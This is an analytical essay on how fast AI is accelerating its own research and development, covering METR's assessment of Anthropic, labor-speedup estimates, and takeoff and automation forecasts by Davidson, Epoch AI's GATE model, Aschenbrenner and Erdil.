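The best measurement so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the staff's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

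The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current 1.9-fold acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speedup in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, although it thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025.

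METR's estimate of 1.9 could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and the best models now score close to full marks on many of them.

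Because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, outsiders who try to judge how fast AI is improving are working with old models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

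Anthropic redacted much of the rest of the case, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to estimate *r* and *a*. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

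The evidence that remains public still counts against the more pessimistic views. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. At Anthropic, progress roughly doubled when labor grew much faster than usual, even though compute didn't. Davidson notes that some economists had expected a shortage of experiment compute to cancel out nearly all the benefit of more research labor.

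He still thinks chips could hold back progress later. For example, discovering some algorithms may require training larger models than anyone has trained yet.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

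Progress comes from training compute and better software. If they normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, and uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software. Software progress depends on labor and experiments. If these have equal weight, the labor speedup has to be the square of the software speedup, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months researchers would have to work faster still, perhaps 10 times as fast.

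The result depends heavily on the weights. The range of 4 to 9 would become about 3 to 5 if labor's exponent were 0.7, and 10 to 39 if it were 0.3.

A tenfold speedup is different from having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra asks the reader to imagine every researcher reading, thinking, typing and talking ten times as fast, so that they live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models, although even a tenfold speedup in Cotra's sense is hard to believe.

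There are good reasons to distrust such reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about the company's models. METR judged the survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people answer questions of this kind badly. Measures of output are not much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier comparison period, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

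When Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered the claim very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. On Cotra's assumptions, even the 1.7-fold acceleration that METR attributes to AI would require researchers to work almost six times as fast. Some well-informed skeptics guessed too low, however. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

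Anthropic has promised to treat a speedup of this size as a warning sign. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

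Anthropic got its speedup without an automated researcher. Its people use AI for a large part of their work but still make the important decisions themselves. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### Doing research and judging it

Those decisions may be the slowest part of the job to automate. An agent that has to make a small model flatter its users less, for example, can try a change, measure how often the model still flatters them, and try again.

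Whether a project is worth doing is much harder to measure. A poor choice may become obvious only months later, and even then the company doesn't know what a better project would have found. In November, models designed tests of AI for METR, and its researchers rated none of the tests useful, which suggests that models are still weak at this kind of judgment.

AI 2027 has the same imbalance. Its Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing them. AI 2027 forecasts that training will close that gap within months.

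A company could partly make up for poor research taste by trying more ideas, as long as experiments take little compute. When they take a lot, picking the right one matters a great deal, so a shortage of chips and poor research taste make each other worse.

### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals.

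The date for the intern has passed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) summarizes data that OpenAI published that September on how much its researchers were using AI. The heaviest-using tenth of these researchers each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days would come to about $1.75 million per researcher.

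The figure still measures only spending. A research intern gets a loosely defined project, works on it for weeks and comes back with a usable result. A researcher could easily spend $7,000 a day on agents without giving them any such project, for example by running hundreds of small coding jobs at once. The figure also leaves out the other nine tenths of OpenAI's researchers.

According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That would be a few months ahead of OpenAI's target for its automated researcher. But the work Claude already leads was probably the easiest to hand over, and the 26 percent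 figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading.

### Patel's change of mind and Naam's doubts

Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would keep it from being very useful in offices, and he still holds that view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". Yet he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

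Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and this fall one of them took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. Critics reply that AI proves things without asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel agrees but thinks this hardly matters for AI research, because a proof is often valuable to mathematicians mainly for the theory it leads to, while AI companies can use a better training method without knowing why it works. A model can find many such methods through persistence and a good memory for ideas from neighboring fields.

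A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work. An AI that optimizes a poor measure will get a high score without becoming more capable. Patel answered that AI research already has some good measures. One is a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, which is the basis of progress in the first stage of training. He also suggested timing how long a model takes to master an unfamiliar video game, or checking whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

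His other reply concerns data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from methods for filtering text and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without knowing any other field. This is useful evidence about the first stage of training, but it doesn't cover the later stages, for which companies have had to buy material from experts in other fields. If office skills depend mostly on such material, faster AI research may not produce those skills as quickly.

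In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it.

In September, six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is equivalent to r × a, which must exceed 1 for an explosion, the present value would be about 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may soon need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He interprets OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak. He also says that he could be wrong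 and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has superseded that claim, at least for Anthropic. The rest of his argument still holds, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of research while companies hand more of the work to AI, then level off once there is nothing left to hand over. METR measured the speed of progress over one year, when the share of work led by Claude was rising very quickly, and couldn't measure what would happen after that share reached 100 percent.

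Davidson separates these questions most clearly. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better models supply a lot more research labor, but only slight evidence that a given amount of research now yields larger improvements. He thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he considers more than society can handle. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about the explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike regardless. By November, he had come to doubt that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about the explosion so much (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

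### Takeoff without a remote worker

If Patel is right, takeoff could begin before AI can serve as a drop-in remote worker. An AI could be very bad at editing video or selling insurance and still greatly speed up AI research, so its failures at ordinary office work are weak evidence of how close takeoff is. In November, none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work matched an employee, while METR reported that AI was already helping Anthropic make progress about twice as fast.

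Anthropic's research sped up before any AI could do a researcher's whole job, and the speedup grew as the company handed over more of the work. This suggests that the share of research AI can do matters most early on, regardless of whether the AI resembles a worker. An automated researcher would therefore be a poor replacement for the automated remote worker as the single event to watch for.

Office work still matters to these forecasts because revenue from customers helps pay for chips. OpenAI now ranks AI that can do AI research above commercially successful models, according to a summary of remarks by its researcher Noam Brown that appears with Naam's essay. But if experiments limit progress as much as labor does, the company needs money for a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating its research. A useful office agent could bring in that money even if it were much less capable than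 an employee.

Patel expects AI to automate office work soon after it automates AI research. He thinks that once AI is good at AI research, it will make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models will have abilities as general as people's. He points out that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and it turned out to be good at almost everything, and that they developed reasoning models on math and simple coding problems before the models proved useful elsewhere. Both examples support his view, but GPT-6 benefited from both advances and still can't edit his videos.

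## One milestone or a rising share of tasks

A single arrival date for a complete automated worker leaves out gains like Anthropic's. Some forecasters therefore track the task share, the fraction of tasks in a job or economy that AI can perform. This share starts near zero and rises toward 100 percent.

Forecasters using the two approaches can describe the same level of automation very differently. If AI can do 60 percent of an accountant's tasks, a forecaster waiting for a drop-in remote worker counts no accountants as automated, while one who tracks the share of tasks counts more than half of the job as automated. People's answers also depend on which question they are asked. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for machines that outperform people at every task.

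*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI abilities that surge over a small set of tasks and abilities that improve more continuously over a broad range. If surges hit one occupation after another, the share of tasks AI can do across the economy could rise smoothly even though each occupation changed suddenly.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

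In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, from 20 percent to 100 percent. These tasks include the mental part of physical jobs such as plumbing. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

The starting point of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5 percent could come from a few one-off successes such as self-driving vehicles, while at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. Twenty percent would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers.

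Davidson assumes that, with enough compute, the algorithms of 2020 could have been used to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His median estimate of the compute required is about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 300 billion times as many as in a large training run of the time. He takes his range of estimates from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Cotra that starts from the human brain. Davidson counts better algorithms, which lower the requirement, as an increase in effective compute.

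Davidson then estimates how much lower the effective compute requirement would be for 20 percent of tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times lower, a gap of 4 OOMs, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He has little evidence to go on. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. In people, a 10 percent larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", calculates that a brain ten times as large would gain 120 points. He thinks that would be enough to cross the gap, and it corresponds to only 1 or 2 OOMs of training compute.

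The size of the gap affects when full automation arrives. If full automation needs 10³⁶ operations regardless of the gap, a wider gap means that AI can do 20 percent of tasks earlier. Takeoff then lasts longer, but AI also starts helping with research sooner, so full automation comes earlier. A slow takeoff is therefore not in itself a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

Effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, more operations per dollar and higher spending. Davidson assumes investment jumps once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. Spending on chip research then grows by about 17 percent a year and spending on software research by about 25 percent. Each year, companies also triple the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run, until they can't raise it any further.

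If AI did nothing to help, crossing the gap would take 8 years in a simple calculation that assumes half an OOM a year, and 12 years in a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks. But AI that can do part of the work also does some of the research on chips and algorithms, and it raises economic output, leaving more money for the next training run. This feedback shortens the 12 years to about 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of about 3 years. The median was lower partly because the typical gap in the simulations was 3.3 OOMs, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

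The table gives the number of years from 20 to 100 percent. Davidson's own estimates adjust the simulations for delays and for the chance of a sudden breakthrough:

| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy | Simulations, AI research | Davidson's estimate, whole economy | Davidson's estimate, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
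| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

AI research takes longer because AI is likely to automate 20 percent of research tasks well before it automates 20 percent of tasks across the economy. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody can measure the training requirement or the gap, the two inputs that affect the result most. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

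Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses newer data.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

How much partial automation helps depends on the tasks left over. Suppose AI does a share *f* of a job *s* times as fast as a person, and the person does the rest at the old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of:

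**1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if AI instantly does 70 percent of the work in a 40-hour week, the other 12 hours remain, so the job goes only 3.3 times as fast. If AI does 99 percent, only 24 minutes remain and the job goes 100 times as fast. In practice, someone also has to check the AI's work. If checking takes four hours a week, automating 70 percent of the work makes the job 2.5 times as fast instead of 3.3.

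| Share of the job AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast as a person | AI is unlimited | AI is unlimited and tasks partly substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 70 percent | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 37 times |
| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 98 to 99 percent doubles the maximum speedup from 50 times to 100, which adds about as much as all the earlier progress combined. So even if the share rises by the same amount every year, output accelerates toward the end, and the arrival of a complete worker can look like a jump. This is probably the best reason to care about when a complete worker arrives.

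Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs its tasks in the same proportions. That is too strict when people can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. A drug company that is short of laboratory staff, for example, could have AI run far more simulations and use the laboratory only for the best candidates. Economists represent this with a parameter called ρ (rho). If AI labor is unlimited and people can move to the tasks that remain, the maximum gain for any negative ρ is:

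**1 / (1 − f)^(1 + 1/|ρ|)**

When ρ is very negative, tasks hardly substitute for one another and the exponent is close to 1, which gives Amdahl's law again. Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3 and produces the last column of the table, where 37 is 3.3 cubed. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no maximum, because enough AI labor can make up for any shortage. The evidence for Davidson's value is weak, and at 90 percent automation, using it instead of strict proportions changes the maximum a hundredfold.

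The formula also depends on people moving to the remaining tasks. If nobody moved and no task could substitute for another, automating 70 percent of the economy would add nothing, because people would still do only as much of the other 30 percent as before. Moving is easiest within a job. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve, describes workers who spend less time processing information and more on coordination, communication and negotiation. It also predicts a fair amount of movement between jobs, as workers who are better at the automated tasks leave for other work.

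A shortage of equipment can also limit output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that without more machines and buildings, world output would rise only about sixfold even if AI did all cognitive work and its labor were unlimited.

### GATE

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to combine a gap like Davidson's with a standard model of economic growth. It works as a loop:

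1. Spending on chips, chip research and software research increases effective compute.
2. Some of the compute trains larger models, which can do more tasks.
3. The rest runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
4. People, digital workers, equipment and natural resources produce output, and part of it pays for more compute and research.

The task share stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100 percent. If that rise spans 4 orders of magnitude and the share starts near zero, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 25 percentage points. A model that falls somewhat short of a task can still do it by using more inference compute, up to a limit.

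GATE counts digital workers much as other forecasters count AI workers, except that each digital worker belongs to a single task. Ten million digital workers that translate documents would not relieve a shortage of negotiators. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which makes tasks slightly harder to substitute for one another than in Davidson's model.

In the announcement that accompanied its *GATE* paper (2025), Epoch AI forecasts that automation will raise growth to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, a common definition of explosive growth, when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

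A rough calculation shows how 30 percent of tasks could have such a large effect. With a ρ of −0.65, unlimited AI labor on those tasks would multiply the economy's effective labor by about 2.5. If labor accounts for 60 percent of output, output would rise by about 70 percent, or about 20 percent a year if the rise is spread over three years. The result depends on having enough digital workers and on people moving quickly to the other 70 percent of tasks.

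Epoch AI added some optional obstacles to its model. Companies may fail to capture the full benefit of their research, investors may doubt that AI can ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers may be unable to change tasks at all. With all three, projected growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

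GATE is much less convincing on dates. It replaces rival companies with an imaginary planner who invests whatever maximizes the population's long-run welfare. The planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, far more than actual investment. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and 2027 begins next month. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a description of how automation might unfold, without relying on the exact numbers.

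GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would speed up growth. It also leaves out two constraints that would slow growth, since it lets AI without a body do every physical task and lets firms reorganize their work around AI at no cost. According to Potlogea and Ho, a software-only intelligence explosion is effectively impossible in the model, because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. GATE therefore can't represent the kind of takeoff that AI 2027 describes, in which research inside one company advances much faster than everything else.

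### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

The cost of reorganizing work is central to a prediction that Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He expected a "sonic boom" in the commercial use of AI, with the jump in economic value "somewhat discontinuous". His reasoning has three premises:

- Agents that can do only part of a job need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change how a firm operates and to build the software around them.
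- Firms take longer to do this work than AI companies take to build a drop-in remote worker.
- A drop-in remote worker needs little of this work, so firms can adopt it quickly for every job that people do remotely.

If all three hold, firms leave most of the value of partial agents unused. When the complete worker arrives, they get the benefit of several generations of progress at once.

Suppose a firm could spend $1 million to fit a partial agent into its accounting department and then save $400,000 a year. The agent would pay for itself in two and a half years. If the firm expects a complete worker in two years, it would do better to wait. Firms that believe Aschenbrenner's forecast would therefore put off using partial agents, which would make the eventual jump larger.

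Davidson uses the same difficulty to argue for a smaller gap. If partial automation takes a lot of reorganizing, AI good enough to be worth the trouble may be only slightly weaker than AI that can do the whole job. He also thinks delays in adoption could keep AI's effect on output small until very late, so AI might be capable of overpowering humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to the economy.

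The drop-in worker hasn't arrived, so the jump is untested, but agents have been in use long enough to give some evidence about the premises. The claim that partial agents need a lot of supporting work has held up fairly well, judging by the engineering behind Claude Code and the money spent on practice environments.

Evidence from programming counts against the idea that firms would leave agents mostly unused until they can do a whole job. Epoch AI studied the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to judge how long each day's contributions would have taken an engineer without AI. By one measure, high-output days rose from 7.3 percent of contributor-days in the last quarter of 2025 to 18.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 25.1 percent in the second. The rise was very fast, but it happened in steps and without an AI that could do all of a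 programmer's work. Epoch AI says the result suggests but does not prove that AI helped, since nobody knows how long the same work would really have taken without it. OpenAI's engineers are also among the users most likely to adopt Codex, because they build it.

Employment figures show no sudden replacement either. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), published by the US Federal Reserve in March, found that employment in programming-heavy occupations kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly. Slower growth in the industries that employ programmers did not explain the change. This fits a rising task share better than a jump, though it would also fit a jump that has not happened yet.

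The premise about easy adoption now looks too simple. Aschenbrenner pictured a sharp difference between agents that need a lot of integration and a worker that needs almost none. But long reasoning, computer use and memory arrived separately and at different levels of quality, and each made agents somewhat easier to use. If this continues, adopting AI will gradually get easier, and firms will have less reason to wait for a finished product. A boom in software also looks unlikely because so much of the value has come early, though a boom is still possible in offices that have barely begun to use agents.

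A boom may also be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that revenue at the leading AI companies was growing about 4.1-fold a year and would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if the trend continued. The project doesn't put much weight on this extrapolation, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. But if revenue did follow that path, about three quarters of the final annual revenue would be added in the last year, which would look like a sonic boom to anyone outside the industry even though the growth rate had never changed.

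### Partial automation before the automated coder

The AI Futures Project still names its forecasts after complete workers, but its model now forecasts the first of them, the automated coder, from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. According to METR, the curve levels off at 105 percent by default. This setting ensures that the curve crosses 100 percent at a definite level of effective compute instead of approaching it forever. The AI Futures Project has used time horizons to estimate where the automated coder falls.

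Until then, programmers and AI share the work. The model assumes that coding tasks can substitute for one another only slightly (ρ = −2), which makes the exponent in the formula for the maximum gain 1.5. If AI can do 70 percent of coding tasks and its labor is unlimited, the company has the equivalent of about 6 times as many programmers. But adding programmers brings diminishing returns. As a rule of thumb in the AI Futures Project's model, having 100 times as many programmers is equivalent to making the original ones 10 times faster. Having 6 times as many therefore speeds up coding by a factor of about 2.5. Research as a whole speeds up less because it also needs compute for experiments.

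The calculation behind AI 2027 estimated a much larger speedup from partial automation. It set one progress multiplier for the present and another for the superhuman coder, then interpolated a curve between them without modelling the share of tasks automated. Halfway along the curve, the bug that Lifland and Jurkovic found gave a multiplier of 3.06. If the task share had risen steadily between the same endpoints and Amdahl's law had held, the multiplier would have been just under 2. The bug accounts for only about half of the difference between the old and new models' estimates of this speedup, and the rest comes from the interpolation method.

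Partial automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute sooner. This increases the share of tasks automated, which speeds up research further and brings the automated coder closer. This feedback is why giving partial automation a smaller effect delayed the December 2025 forecast so much. The stage after coding is also gradual. AI replaces researchers once its judgment is better than theirs, starting with the weakest, so a company's average research taste improves slowly at first.

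The automated coder could arrive without any noticeable event. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 that a company has an automated coder once it would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI.

In the simpler model that METR published in February 2026, AI does a growing share of AI research but never all of it. The tasks can't substitute for one another, so if AI does a fraction f of them, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − f). The model forecasts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, but that forecast deserves less weight than the model's design because the author built it in about 15 hours, months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. At 99 percent, a company would get up to 100 times as much research labor from the same staff, but it would still need people for the last 1 percent. By the AI Futures Project's definition, it might never have a superhuman AI researcher.

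## The case that remote work will be automated later

In April 2025, three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Outside the AI industry, that is early. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Erdil mentions, thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away. But most people in the field expected full automation much sooner than Erdil did, and Amodei expected AI to surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years.

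Like the people he is arguing against, Erdil treats computing power as a main driver of AI progress and thinks explosive economic growth is quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy. But he doubts that a few more years of current trends will produce that much automation.

### Which trend to extend

Erdil questions which trend supports the usual argument for early dates, that AI has improved so much in five years that it can't have far to go. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and labor's share of the US economy has changed so little that extrapolating it gives a date a century or more away. He suspects that people are instead extrapolating from how impressive the models seem, but nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do every remote job.

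He considers revenue more reliable, and thinks Nvidia's is probably the best series to use. Nvidia publishes it every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

He then estimates the revenue at which AI would have taken over remote work. He starts with the $7.4 trillion a year that US employers pay for jobs people could do from home, a figure based on Dingel and Neiman's estimate of these jobs' share of wages. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

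If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 it had grown in a nearly straight line, adding about $20 billion in annual revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks 250 years is much too pessimistic and expects something in between, partly because of what happened to internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. By his count, it has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation.

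In his compromise, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. On a straight line it would fall by half. The table shows how much this choice matters. It starts from the $115 billion that Nvidia's data center business took in during the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI, and assumes that the first doubling takes one year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years until revenue reaches $20 trillion |
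|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| 10 percent | 11 |
| 20 percent | 17 |
| 30 percent | 31 |
| 50 percent (a straight line) | About 170 |

A slowdown of 10 percent per doubling would put full automation 11 years away, and Erdil's median of 20 years requires a slowdown of more than 20 percent. These figures contradict his claim that the exact rate affects the date but not his general conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. His forecast depends largely on his judgment of how closely AI will follow the internet.

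The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful, because it assumes that AI would cost as much as people now earn for the same work and that Nvidia would collect all the money. If competition cut the price of remote work to a tenth of today's wages, AI could do all of it for $2 trillion a year.

Forecasters with earlier dates also object that revenue lags behind what AI can do, so it is weak evidence of when AI could do the work. But the lag is probably shorter for Nvidia than for most companies, because its customers order chips for the demand they expect.

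### When chips match brains

Erdil also estimates when the world will have enough chips to do the work. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, so he looks for the date when the world's AI chips can do as much computation as all human brains. He puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what one H100 can do at 16-bit precision. His calculation for 2045 runs as follows:

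1. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.
2. Spending of $10 trillion a year will then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second.
3. Eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵ operations a second.
4. The chips can therefore do about ten times as much computation as all the brains in the world.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, enough to match 4 million human brains. Reaching 10²⁶ in 20 years would take growth of about 66 percent a year. At that rate, chips would match the combined computing power of all human brains around 2040.

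So far the stock has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 20 million brains on Erdil's figures. If it kept tripling every year, it would match 8 billion people by the middle of 2031. It probably can't keep tripling, because spending on chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

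The comparison also includes many brains that do no remote work, such as those of children and sleeping people. A billion knowledge workers on 40-hour weeks use about as much computation as 240 million brains working nonstop. A stock that tripled every year would reach that level in the spring of 2028. But chips that run models may reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, which would delay that date by one to three years.

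The estimate of how much computation the brain performs is the weakest input, because estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold difference moves the date by about two years if the stock of chips triples annually, and by four and a half years at the growth rate Erdil's calculation implies. Even an exact figure wouldn't determine how much computation an AI needs to do the same work. Erdil says it is unclear whether AI will be more or less efficient than the brain, and he treats equality as a sensible default.

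Erdil has himself made some of the arguments that AI workers should be more productive than people. A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, and it can use its limited chips to replace its most productive workers first. But AI companies already had these advantages in 2025, and their revenue came to only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent in the world, roughly the world's output per person. He saw no reason to expect much more until AI had automated a large part of the economy.

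### Moravec's paradox

Forecasters who predict early dates often point out that once a computer can do a task, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than people. Erdil thinks this advantage shrinks as AI moves on to other kinds of work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at agentic tasks such as those done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports.

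He explains the pattern with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers tend to be good at tasks people find hard, such as multiplying 100-digit numbers, and to struggle with things people do without thinking. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, gave Patel the evolutionary explanation. Advanced language emerged perhaps 100,000 years ago and chess is far more recent, so evolution has had little time to make brains good at them. It has had vastly longer to improve seeing, moving and pursuing goals, so computers have to compete with brains that are close to optimized for those tasks.

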